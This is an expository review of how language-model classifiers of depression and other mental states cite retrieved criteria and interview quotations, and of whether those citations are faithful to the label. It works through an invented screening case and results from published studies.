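# Retrieval-grounded explanations for language-model classifiers of mental states

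## What these classifiers do and what a citation could let someone check

A psychological classifier is a computer system that assigns a mental-state label, a symptom label or a severity score to a person's text or speech. Researchers have built such systems for social-media posts, chats and recorded interviews, often to screen for depression. Many recent ones run on a language model and print an explanation next to the label. Some of these explanations cite passages from a knowledge base, a curated collection of material such as symptom definitions and diagnostic criteria, and often the person's own words as well. Developers add the citations so that a clinician, a patient or an auditor can check the label. How much they can check depends on what each citation points to and how the system produced the label.

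Take an invented case. Nora works in a warehouse and is taking part in an automated screening interview. The interviewer asks how the past few weeks have been, and she answers:

> "Not great. I moved to the night shift three weeks ago, so I sleep maybe four hours in the daytime. I'm exhausted all the time. My sister says she can't enjoy anything any more, and I worry about her. I still go to choir on Sundays, I look forward to that all week. My supervisor told me off the other day and I felt pretty useless for a couple of days."

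A classifier processes the transcript and prints this:

> Label: likely depressed (estimated PHQ-8 score: 10).
>
> Explanation: Nora reports constant tiredness ("I'm exhausted all the time", 3 points), short sleep ("I sleep maybe four hours", 3 points), loss of pleasure ("can't enjoy anything any more", 3 points) and low self-worth ("felt pretty useless", 1 point). The knowledge base lists "fatigue or loss of energy nearly every day" and "markedly diminished interest or pleasure" among the symptoms of a major depressive episode.

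The PHQ-8 is an eight-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The usual cut-off is 10, which is Nora's score. Every quotation in the explanation is accurate, but one is about her sister.

### From transcript to cited label

*From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models are used in mental health. For assessment, the models detect signs of depression, anxiety and suicide risk in posts and forum messages, and help score standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 (the PHQ-8 plus an item on suicidal thoughts).

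A language model predicts which words are likely, given the words around them. It uses this same procedure to produce both the label and the rationale, meaning the reasons it states for the label, so the rationale need not describe how the model reached the label. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that even when a model writes out its reasoning step by step, it remains unclear whether the output followed from those steps.

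In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system turns the input into a query, fetches the closest passages from some collection and adds them to the text the model receives before it writes its output. The collection can be a textbook, but it can also be the interview being classified. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this second kind, called RED. For each PHQ-8 symptom, RED fetches the snippet of transcript closest to a query about that symptom, and a language model decides whether to fetch another. A language model then assigns the label from the collected snippets, supplemented with some general knowledge about social situations, and the snippets also serve as the explanation.

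Retrieval seems to improve the classifier's labels as well as help the reader. Zhang and colleagues tested several set-ups with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They scored each with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the depressed and non-depressed groups equal weight and has a maximum of 100. Direct prompting scored 78.9, plain retrieval 84.4 and the full RED system 90.0.

*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) describes DSM5AgentFlow, which cites both a diagnostic manual and the person being diagnosed. It fetches the five most relevant passages from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and a model then writes a diagnosis with a rationale. One rationale ties three weeks of auditory hallucinations to criterion A1 and quotes the client ("I know these voices aren't real") as a sign of partial insight. This client, like all the others in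 the study, was simulated by another language model. Still, the rationale looks like something a reviewer could audit.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Whether an explanation looks auditable is a matter of plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. A clinician with Nora's printout is in much the same position.

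Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness therefore relies on a proxy, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions.

To assess explainability, Ozgun and colleagues took one transcript per model, counted the tags that marked symptoms and quotations, and looked for cited DSM-5 clauses and numbered steps. These checks show whether an explanation has the form of an audit trail, but not whether it is accurate. GPT-4.1-Nano inserted 29 symptom tags but no tagged client quotations. High scores from a language-model grader did not indicate accuracy either. The grader scored Llama-4 and Mistral-Saba highest, averaging 4.26 to 4.41 out of 5 on a rubric that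 included how well the diagnosis was justified. Those two models had the lowest diagnostic accuracy of the four, at 52% and 57%, compared with 70% for Qwen-QWQ.

### Case evidence and criterion passages

Nora's explanation mixes two kinds of citation. "I'm exhausted all the time" is case evidence, which is the person's own words quoted in support of a label. "Fatigue or loss of energy nearly every day" is a criterion passage, which is text from the knowledge base that defines a symptom or disorder.

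The inference needs both a criterion passage and a transcript passage. Without the criterion, a reader can't see why tiredness should count towards depression, or how much tiredness is enough. From the words "nearly every day", for example, a checker knows to look in the transcript for how often Nora feels tired. But the criterion was written before her interview and would be just as true if she had reported nine hours of sleep and plenty of energy, so it cannot show that she has the symptom. An explanation that cites DSM-5 five times and never cites the transcript therefore gives no evidence about her.

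Case evidence has a different weakness, because words on the right topic may be about someone other than the user. To guard against this, the annotation rules of eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting mental-health risks from social media, count a sentence as relevant only if it addresses the symptom and gives explicit information about the user's own state (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). "I feel quite happy lately" counts as relevant to sadness because it bears on whether the writer is sad.

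Software struggles to tell whether a statement describes the user's own state. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) instructed a language model to extract only first-person statements of symptoms from Reddit posts. It still labeled "they get really violent" as agitation, although the writer worked at a clinic and was describing children there. It also labeled "I dont really have any idea what I'm talking about" as worthlessness, although the post was about tax advice. Manduru and Domeniconi then added a separate step in which the model must decide whether at least one of the selected quotations describes the user's own state before any score is assigned.

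### Five questions for a checker

Someone with a cited explanation in hand can ask five questions about it:

1. Is the source sound and relevant?
2. Is the quotation real?
3. Does the cited text support the inference?
4. Did the cited material affect the label?
5. Does the label measure the mental state?

A good answer to one guarantees little about the next, and Nora's explanation shows how the answers can diverge.

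Nora's sources are sound, since the criterion passages come from diagnostic criteria and concern symptoms that at least came up in the conversation. But *MIND* (2026), a paper on a system for psychiatric consultations, warns that unfiltered passages can mislead when a patient's account is metaphorical or underspecified. If Nora had said that she was "dead by Friday", a similarity search might well have retrieved a passage on suicidal thoughts.

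A program can check whether a quotation is real, which is the easiest thing to settle. Manduru and Domeniconi standardize capitalization, quotation marks and spacing, then keep a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken string in the original post. All four of Nora's quotations would pass this test, including the one about her sister.

The explanation fails on support. "Can't enjoy anything any more" describes the sister, so it gives Nora no points for loss of pleasure. Without those three points, her total is 7, below the cut-off. The explanation also omits evidence in the transcript against the symptom, which is that Nora looks forward to choir all week. The quotation about sleep starts just after the mention of the night shift and stops just before "in the daytime", so it leaves out an ordinary reason for both the short sleep and the exhaustion.

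Nora's estimated total of 10 could also be too low, because it counts as zero four items that never come up directly: low mood, appetite, concentration, and slowed or restless movement. Those items could add anything from 0 to 12 points. Manduru and Domeniconi object to scoring such items as zero, because a symptom may be present even when there is no evidence of it. They leave these items unscored in their main set-up and suggest that a clinician could ask about them directly.

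None of this shows whether the cited material affected the label. Suppose two systems print the same text about Nora. One adds the four item scores and compares the sum with 10. The other arrives at "likely depressed" from her opening words, "Not great", or from some unidentified pattern, and then collects quotations that fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the second process post-rationalization. In their example, a model learns in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct and looks identical to one that the model used. They reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for a citation that supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

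Finding out whether cited text affected the label requires testing the classifier. One way is ablation, which means removing the sentence about the sister, or the criterion passage, and running the classifier again to see whether the label changes. Text can also cause a label without supporting it, which is the reverse of post-rationalization. If the label changes to "not depressed" when the sentence about the sister is removed, that sentence caused the original label even though it was not a reason for it.

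Even if Nora herself had said she could not enjoy anything, and ablation had confirmed the role of every quotation, the label could still be wrong about her mental state. The PHQ-8 counts how often tiredness has bothered a person, whatever the cause, so a night worker's fatigue scores the same three points as a depressed person's. The meaning of "likely depressed" depends on the reference standard, which is the questionnaire score, interview or diagnosis the developers used to judge the classifier's labels. The printed explanation contains no evidence of how good that standard is.

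### The PHQ-8, DAIC-WOZ and eRisk

The PHQ-8 covers eight symptoms over the past two weeks: loss of interest or pleasure, depressed mood, disturbed sleep, fatigue, appetite changes, low self-esteem, poor concentration, and slowed or restless movement. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* defines "several days" as 2 to 6 days out of 14 and "nearly every day" as 12 to 14. It treats totals of 10 to 14 as moderate symptoms and 20 or more as severe. A total of 10 or more is a screening result, not a diagnosis. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, in which about half of those who scored 10 or more met the questionnaire's own rule for major depressive disorder.

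DAIC-WOZ is the standard collection of interviews. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the official University of Southern California page, lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, with an average of 16. An animated interviewer called Ellie asked the questions while a person in another room controlled her, hence "Wizard of Oz". Researchers receive transcripts, audio and data on facial features. The binary label in USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* documentation depends only on whether the PHQ-8 score is 10 or more.

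*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants completed the questionnaire before the session. The reference label therefore does not depend on what they later told Ellie, and a transcript may contain little that a system could quote to support it. Zheng and colleagues had three mental health professionals link passages in the transcripts to PHQ-8 symptoms, and allowed them to depart from the questionnaire where the conversation clearly contradicted it. Before the three discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even trained readers did not always pick out the same evidence.

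eRisk has run every year since 2017 and works mostly with Reddit histories. In the 2025 early-detection task, Parapar and colleagues released discussion threads one at a time for 102 users in a depression group and 807 in a control group, and after each thread a system had to raise an alert or wait. The threads include everyone else's messages, which is the problem of Nora's sister on a much larger scale. Other eRisk tasks concern single symptoms and use the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), another depression questionnaire. The collections from 2019 to 2021 pair each user's posts with that user's BDI-II answers.

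These histories contain little usable case evidence. An ordinary similarity search that Manduru and Domeniconi ran on the 2019 collection returned about 147 posts per user, and on average annotators had marked only 9% of them as showing a symptom. Their own method, which looks for first-person statements, returned 86 posts per user and raised the share to 17%.

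## The knowledge base and how passages are retrieved from it

The criterion passages in Nora's printout come from text that the developers collected before she spoke. The text and search method they chose determine which definition appears next to her words and how much a checker can learn from it.

### What developers store

Some systems search a diagnostic manual directly, as DSM5AgentFlow does with DSM-5. Mashayekhi (2025), in *Developing AI for Mental Health*, used ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Her system stored the definitions of 17 ICD-11 entries and used them to label social-media posts, mostly from X, as normal, depressed or suicidal. Manuals are authoritative, but they are written for clinicians who read whole pages and know the vocabulary.

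Other developers rewrite the manual as short entries. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Depression Detection on Social Media with DSM-V Guided RAG*, built a collection of 329 entries derived from DSM-5, which experts reviewed. An entry can also hold paraphrases and rules for telling neighboring symptoms apart. Here is an invented one:

> People may describe fatigue or loss of energy as "wiped out", "running on empty" or "no energy for anything". Tiredness in someone else does not count, nor does "tired of" meaning "fed up". If the person mentions only hours of sleep, the relevant entry is Sleep disturbance.

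The paraphrases make the entry easier to find. The rules help both the model and a checker, who can see that "I'm exhausted all the time" counts here and "I sleep maybe four hours" does not.

A knowledge graph stores concepts as points and the relations between them as links. Saxena and Gaur (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, describe a patient who mentions a violent father and says that her "brain won't shut off" at night. The graph links adverse childhood experiences to sleep disorders, and sleep disorders to depression. One of their systems starts from the concepts in the patient's words, follows one or two links and adds what it finds to the search query. A reader can inspect that path to see why the system retrieved a passage on trauma and depression, but the path is not evidence that this patient's insomnia comes from her childhood.

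The store can also consist of other people's posts. *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis* (Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis, 2025) uses a collection of Reddit posts, each labelled as depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or suicidal ideation. For every new post, the system fetches the three most similar posts in the collection and gives them to the model as examples. RED, the interview system described earlier, instead searches the person's own transcript, so it fetches case evidence.

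### Resemblance and rule

A retrieved post supports the label "depression" when the person writes like people whose posts have that label, while a retrieved criterion supports it when the person reports what the definition requires. A reader can check the match to a criterion clause by clause, asking whether Nora's exhaustion is fatigue and whether she has it nearly every day. The reader can't check a resemblance this way, because a similarity score doesn't show why two posts are alike. Both people may feel hopeless, or both may be students writing about exams.

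Retrieving posts by similarity also carries over any mistakes in their labels. Kermani and colleagues print a sample post labeled "Suicide Watch", although its author writes, "I'm pretty sure my friend is suicidal". If Nora posted asking for advice about her sister, this post could closely match hers without being good evidence that Nora herself is suicidal.

Unlike any manual, example posts show how people write about their symptoms. Several projects try to keep this advantage and add a reason that a reader can examine. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a psychologist labeled Reddit posts for the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression and wrote a short clinical rationale for each label. A system that retrieved one of these posts could also show the rationale. The system in *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* matches each tweet to a prototype of a symptom, so the reader at least learns which symptom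 the match is based on.

Bao and Otero (2026), in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, compress labeled sentences into short guidelines on what counts as evidence for each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. A model then classifies new sentences with these guidelines in its prompt. Across eight models, this method gave the best overall F1, a score that combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels the model finds. The gains were especially large for rare symptoms. Readers can dispute what a guideline says, which they can't do with a similarity score, but these guidelines are based on annotators' past decisions rather than a manual.

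### From a person's words to a passage

The developers split the stored text into pieces before any search. Mashayekhi used pieces of 500 characters, with an overlap of 50 characters between neighbouring pieces. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a 40-document collection for answering mental-health questions, split into pieces of 220 words with an overlap of 40 words. The overlap reduces the damage when a cut falls in the middle of a sentence.

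An embedding model then converts each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model converts the person's words into a query vector, and the system compares the two, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

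Here *q* is the vector for the person's words and *d* is the vector for a stored passage. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the remark imagined earlier, Nora says she is "dead by Friday", meaning worn out. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a simple meaning, but this example uses only two, the first for tiredness and the second for death. The mention of Friday suggests a working week, which raises the first number, but "dead" raises the second more, so the query is (2, 3). The passage on fatigue is (4, 1) and the passage on suicidal thoughts is (1, 4).

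- Fatigue: (2×4 + 3×1) / (√13 × √17) = 11 / 14.87 = 0.74
- Suicidal thoughts: (2×1 + 3×4) / (√13 × √17) = 14 / 14.87 = 0.94

The search ranks the passage on suicidal thoughts first, so the system could quote that passage exactly, from a highly reliable source, next to a remark about being tired.

Similar errors occur with real posts. Manduru and Domeniconi found that a similarity search matched a message telling someone "You are not worthless or a failure" to the questionnaire answer "I feel I am a total failure as a person". It also matched a post about looking forward to a future relationship to an answer about a hopeless future, and it missed a post whose author wrote of hating themselves every day because of their grades. Their searches run in the other direction, from questionnaire answers to a user's posts, but the cosine of two vectors is the same whichever one is the query.

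After scoring, the system keeps the *k* highest-ranked passages. Kermani and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Mashayekhi all set *k* to 3. With a fixed *k*, the system returns that many passages even if none are relevant. If the knowledge base contains only symptom definitions, the system will retrieve three of them for Nora's remark that she looks forward to choir all week.

Raising *k* retrieves more relevant passages but also more irrelevant ones. Manduru and Domeniconi took 144 sentences that each express at least two symptoms and used embedding models to rank the 21 BDI-II items for each sentence. With one common model, raising *k* from two to four increased the share of true symptoms found from 38% to 57% but lowered the share of retrieved items that were correct from 56% to 42%.

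The amount of retrieved text can also distort a severity score. When Manduru and Domeniconi gave the scoring model every extracted quotation, its scores rose with the number of quotations (a correlation of about 0.5), although that number was almost uncorrelated with the users' own questionnaire answers (0.02 to 0.03). A user who mentions insomnia in twelve posts does not necessarily sleep worse than one who mentions it once. Keeping only a small, varied set of quotations raised exact agreement with the users' answers by 1.9 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the year of the collection.

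Cosine is one of several possible scores. Oh and colleagues used BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It would miss "wiped out" unless the entry for fatigue contained that phrase. Mashayekhi compared four measures on 200 posts, and macro-F1 ranged from 61.9 with cosine to 67.4 with straight-line distance. These two measures give the same ranking when all vectors have the same length, so the difference comes from vector length or from chance in a small sample. The choice of measure can change which definition a reader sees, but printouts don't show which measure was used.

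### What curation secures

With a curated store, a checker can trace a passage to its source, look up the wording, find out who reviewed it and see whether the system quoted it correctly. None of this is possible when a model recites criteria from memory. It also depends on the developers recording the edition. The abstract by Li and colleagues refers both to entries derived from "DSM-V" and to criteria from "DSM-V-TR", a later text revision, so a reader would want to know which one a given entry follows.

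A knowledge base reviewed by experts may still lack material on the problems people bring to it. In *Mind the Gap*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 387 curated documents from mindline.sg, Singapore's national mental-health platform, with 978 posts in which people asked a therapist for help. They looked for subjects that came up often in the posts but had few or unhelpful documents. The largest gap was in self-critical thoughts and low self-worth.

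Better searching can make up for part of such a gap. Chan and colleagues added articles aimed at the gaps in the library until its results came within about 5% of those from a library of 8,027 documents. Plain similarity search needed 318% more documents to reach that level, while a version that first rewrote the person's question and then had a language model re-rank the results needed 42% more. These figures are rough, because language models wrote most of the new articles and graded the results. They also concern advice for people seeking help, where a missing article makes the answer less useful, whereas a classifier that lacks the right definition can cite the nearest wrong one.

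Splitting the text can separate symptoms from the other requirements for a diagnosis. In DSM-5, a major depressive episode requires at least five symptoms within the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and must not be due to a substance or another medical condition. A 500-character piece that contains the line on fatigue may contain none of these requirements. Nora clearly reports neither low mood nor loss of interest, so a checker would need the missing text to object to her label.

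Some developers leave these conditions out on purpose. The definitions in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) omit duration, frequency, severity, impairment and the criteria for ruling out other disorders, because the task is to decide whether a single sentence expresses a symptom. That is reasonable for labeling sentences, and the paper warns that the definitions are not a complete set of diagnostic rules. The omissions become a problem when a system adds up sentence labels and cites the same definitions to support the output "likely depressed". The system in *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (2024) restores some information about time by checking posts against DSM-5 criteria and modeling how the user's mood changes over their posting history.

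Criteria may also fit some groups badly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Enhancing Psychiatric Interviews* (So, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with ten North Korean defectors living in South Korea. The two clinicians who labeled the transcripts excluded thoughts and feelings typical of adjusting to a new culture. A similarity search won't make this exclusion unless someone writes it into the knowledge base, and it may well match a newcomer's loneliness to a depressive symptom.

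Finally, the experts who write the manuals disagree. For example, So and colleagues took their labels for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from DSM-5 and those for complex PTSD from ICD-11, because DSM-5 has no separate diagnosis of complex PTSD. A system that searched only DSM-5 could not cite criteria for it. Criteria also change between editions. DSM-IV excluded most people who had lost a loved one within the past two months from a diagnosis of depression, and DSM-5 dropped that exclusion. Readers can learn from an accurate citation which side of such a dispute the system's developers took, but not whether that side is right.

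### Whether retrieval improves the labels

RED's large gain came from picking relevant snippets out of a long interview. Results for systems that bring in outside text are much less consistent.

Kermani and colleagues compared four ways of using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On the Reddit collection, fine-tuning the model (training it further on labeled posts) gave 80% accuracy, asking for a label without examples gave 68%, retrieving three similar labeled posts as examples gave 56%, and showing randomly chosen examples gave 45%. On a second task, sorting tweets by emotion, the methods ranked in the same order, at 91%, 49%, 47% and 39%. With this small model, similar examples worked better than random ones, but both were worse than no examples.

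Mashayekhi tested the retrieval of definitions with two models on two separate tasks: telling depressed posts from normal ones, and telling suicidal posts from normal ones. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Task and model | No retrieval | ICD-11 passages | ICD-11 passages and labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GPT-4o-mini | 89.6 | 87.3 | 89.5 |
| Depression, Mistral-7B | 87.8 | 81.9 | 91.4 |
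| Suicide, GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Suicide, Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 91.0 | 93.8 |

Retrieved definitions made both models worse at detecting depression. They helped one model detect suicidal posts and left the other almost unchanged. Mashayekhi suggests that the formal language of ICD-11 fits badly with casual posts, and that this mismatch does more harm where the distinction is already subtle, as it is between depression and ordinary unhappiness. This is plausible but untested. The results in the last column are better, but the thesis has no condition with labeled examples and no retrieval, so the examples may account for all of the improvement. Where the labels came from is also unknown, and in one post labeled "normal", the writer doubts they can live long.

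The contents of the store mattered more than any of this. In a pilot on 200 posts, Mistral-7B scored 73.8 with ICD-11 definitions and about 32 with abstracts of scientific articles. Combining the definitions with 40 abstracts gave 33, so the abstracts seem to have crowded out the useful passages.

Saxena and Gaur report the accuracy, in percent, of two retrieval methods. One uses the knowledge graph to expand the query and rank passages. The other puts the retrieved passages in the order of a clinical questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. They compare both with MentalLLaMA-33B, a language model that was fine-tuned on mental-health text and does not use retrieval.

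| Task | Samples | Graph-guided | Questionnaire-ordered | MentalLLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 2,150 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Anxiety | 1,890 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| PTSD | 1,456 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| Suicide risk | 987 | 76.3 | 89.1 | 75.6 |
| Stress | 2,341 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| Bipolar disorder | 678 | 73.4 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Eating disorders | 543 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
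| Self-harm risk | 834 | 77.1 | 83.2 | 77.8 |

The graph-guided method is ahead of MentalLLaMA on five tasks and behind on three, never by more than 1.3 points. For bipolar disorder, the difference amounts to about six samples. The questionnaire-ordered method has a big lead on suicide risk and a solid one on self-harm, but comes last on every other task. These results don't support the paper's description of both methods as consistently stronger than MentalLLaMA. The retrieval systems also use a different and much smaller language model, so it is impossible to tell how much retrieval contributed without testing that model on its own.

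Other results are mixed. Li and colleagues report that combining their DSM-5 entries with a fine-tuned model improved detection on three datasets. In *SpeechT-RAG*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary text retrieval did little to improve depression detection, partly, they believe, because much of the useful signal is in how people speak. So and colleagues saw no significant improvement from retrieval in their interview study. In question answering, Oh and colleagues found that retrieving for every question made answers slightly more specific but slightly worse overall, and increased failures on questions designed to provoke unsafe replies. Retrieving for only 9% of ordinary questions avoided the drop in quality.

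Given this evidence, I would not expect a criterion passage to improve a label by default. Most of these tests used small models or models from 2024, and newer models may need the definitions even less or make better use of them. Helping readers check the label is a good reason to add criteria, but developers need to test for that benefit and for accuracy separately.

### Definitions without a search

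When retrieval fails to help, the definition may have been useless or the search may have fetched the wrong one. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, avoid this ambiguity by putting the definitions directly in the prompt. They used spoken narratives from 1,437 people in a health program for responders to the 2001 World Trade Center attacks. Each person sat alone in a room and answered questions on a screen for an average of seven and a half minutes. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist (PCL), which has 17 items and a 68-point range. Eleven language models then estimated each person's PCL score from the transcript.

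The researchers varied what they told the models, adding information such as a short definition of each of the four groups of symptoms: re-experiencing, avoidance, dysphoria and hyperarousal. They tested these additions most fully on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also compared direct scoring with subscale scoring. In direct scoring, the model gives a single number for overall severity. In subscale scoring, it gives a number for each group of symptoms, and the program combines them into a total.

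| Llama 3.1 70B, no example transcripts | Correlation with PCL | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Subscales, no definitions | 0.407 | 13.9 |
| Subscales, with definitions | 0.426 | 11.0 |
| Direct, no definitions | 0.443 | 11.0 |
| Direct, with definitions | 0.463 | 10.0 |

Definitions helped a little under both ways of scoring. But when the prompt for direct scoring also contained three example transcripts with their scores, adding definitions increased the average error from 12.6 to 13.6 points. Combining the definitions with the interview questions and a request for supporting excerpts gave a lower correlation (0.413) than adding nothing.

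The error was smallest, at 7.8 points, when the model was given a summary of how scores are usually distributed and a warning against extreme scores unless the text strongly supported them. This information isn't about the person or the meaning of PTSD, but it can still change someone's score, and a printout that cites only symptom definitions would not show this.

Direct scoring beat subscale scoring, both with and without definitions. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest this may be because splitting the judgment into four adds noise to each part, which then accumulates in the total. They point to the correlations between the four groups of symptoms, which averaged 0.71 in people's own answers but only 0.53 in the model's estimates.

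Scoring each symptom separately loses some accuracy but lets people inspect how the total was reached. Because Nora's printout gives points for each symptom, a reader could subtract the three that rest on the quotation about her sister. If the system had printed only "10", the reader could still object to the quotation but could not work out how much it changed the score. In the PTSD study, scoring the parts lowered the correlation by about 0.04 and, with definitions supplied, raised the average error by one point on a 68-point range. That loss seems acceptable for a screening tool whose results people are supposed to challenge, provided the system computes the total from the parts it prints.

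## Whether the label is computed before, with or from the cited evidence

Nora's printout would look the same whether the system added up her item scores to get the label or chose the label first. Which one it did depends on how the developers ordered the steps.

In a label-first design, the classifier assigns the label and a later step looks for sources that fit it. In a single-pass design, a language model receives the transcript and the retrieved passages, and writes the label and the cited explanation in one output. In an evidence-only design, one step extracts evidence from the transcript, and the system then computes the label using only that evidence.

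### What each design guarantees

If a label-first system fetches the DSM-5 line on fatigue after it has labeled Nora, that line cannot have affected her label. It can still be a correct citation, and a reader can use it to judge whether the label is reasonable. Nora's own words, such as "I'm exhausted all the time", may well have contributed to the label, because the classifier processed the whole transcript. But the later search picks quotations because they fit the label, so a reader can't tell from its choice which words contributed.

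*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that traces sources from signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, after the model has written its text. This at least looks for the sources' influence on the text, but the signals are hard to interpret. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that attention scores reflect unknown interactions among all the words of the input, so a heat map of them can mislead.

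Adding sources afterwards does have advantages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with citing while writing, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly all the methods tested. On one question-answering collection, the most advanced method of citing afterwards included 75% of the sources it should have cited, against 37% for the most advanced method of citing while writing. On a fact-checking collection, citing while writing was more often correct (94% against 75%) but had much lower coverage (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

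That advice concerns how complete and correct the citations are. The study did not measure whether a source affected the text, and in the fact-checking test, the method that cites afterwards began its search only once the statement was fixed. Developers of a psychological classifier who followed the advice might give readers more material to check, but the criterion passages would not have influenced the label.

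*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on language models that cite evidence. Of the approaches that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before the model writes and 18% retrieve it afterwards. DSM5AgentFlow is in the first group because it searches DSM-5 before it writes a diagnosis.

A single-pass design guarantees only that the passages were in the model's input when it wrote the label. The passages could have affected the label, but so could everything else in the transcript and everything the model learned in training. The model could still post-rationalize, and only tests on the running system can show how often it does.

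The order of the output also matters, because each word a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it. An explanation printed after the label cannot have contributed to the label. The plain-retrieval prompt that Zhang and colleagues compared with RED uses this order. Its output template puts the total PHQ-8 score first, then the diagnosis, then an explanation of the item scores. Newer models often write out reasoning before they answer, though, so they may have scored the items earlier, in text that the reader may never see. If the prompt asks for the explanation first, the stated reasons can affect the label, but so can the rest of the transcript, which is still in the model's input.

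An evidence-only design gives a stronger guarantee because the final step receives only the evidence. In a well-known version called FRESH, Jain and colleagues trained one model on full texts and used it to score the importance of each word. They kept only the highest-scoring part of each text and trained a second classifier that received only these extracts, so it cannot have used any word outside them.

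The loss in accuracy varied by task. Given 30% of each movie review, the best FRESH classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that received the full review. On single sentences cut to a fifth of their length, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that received the full sentence.

Some systems come close to this design but leave the last step to a language model. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) provides numbered interview passages for each PHQ-8 item. For one participant's depressed mood, it cites two passages, including one in which the participant speaks of having hit "rock bottom". A language model produces the final score of 3 points, which matches the participant's own answer. To find out what else could have affected that score, a reader needs the model's complete input as well as the list of passages.

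### RED: from a profile to a label

RED also ends with a language model, and it shows how much can happen between the transcript and the quotations. The system works in six steps:

1. A language model processes the whole interview and writes a short profile of the participant. The prompt asks for details such as occupation and mood.
2. A model uses the profile to rewrite the standard question for each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms as a personal one.
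3. For each symptom, an embedding search fetches the snippet closest to the personal question. A model judges whether the snippets so far are enough to assess the symptom. If they are not, it writes a follow-up question and the search continues.
4. A model makes a preliminary assessment of each symptom from the snippets.
5. The system extracts events from the text, such as "supervisor, told off, Nora", and looks up similar ones in COKE, a collection of 1,200 social situations with the thoughts, actions and emotions that might accompany them. By default it keeps the two closest matches.
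6. A model scores all eight symptoms again in the light of the events and the COKE entries, adds up the points and assigns the label.

The sixth step lets the model base the score on more than the quotations. Under the prompt, the model must analyze each event while "thinking expansively about its potential psychological impact", and consider "unconscious patterns or secondary effects". Nora said that a telling-off made her feel useless for a couple of days. The model could then add a point for poor concentration because people who have been criticized at work often brood, although she never mentioned concentration. A reader who has only the snippets can't tell which points come from her words and which come from a general belief about such events.

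The macro-F1 scores given earlier for GPT-4o are for the 35 people in the DAIC-WOZ development set. They look less clear-cut next to the results for a larger group of 142 people, which combines the development and training sets.

| Method | 35 people | 142 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 78.9 | 75.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 84.4 | 78.7 |
| Retrieval with personal questions | 84.4 | 78.9 |
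| Full RED | 90.0 | not reported |

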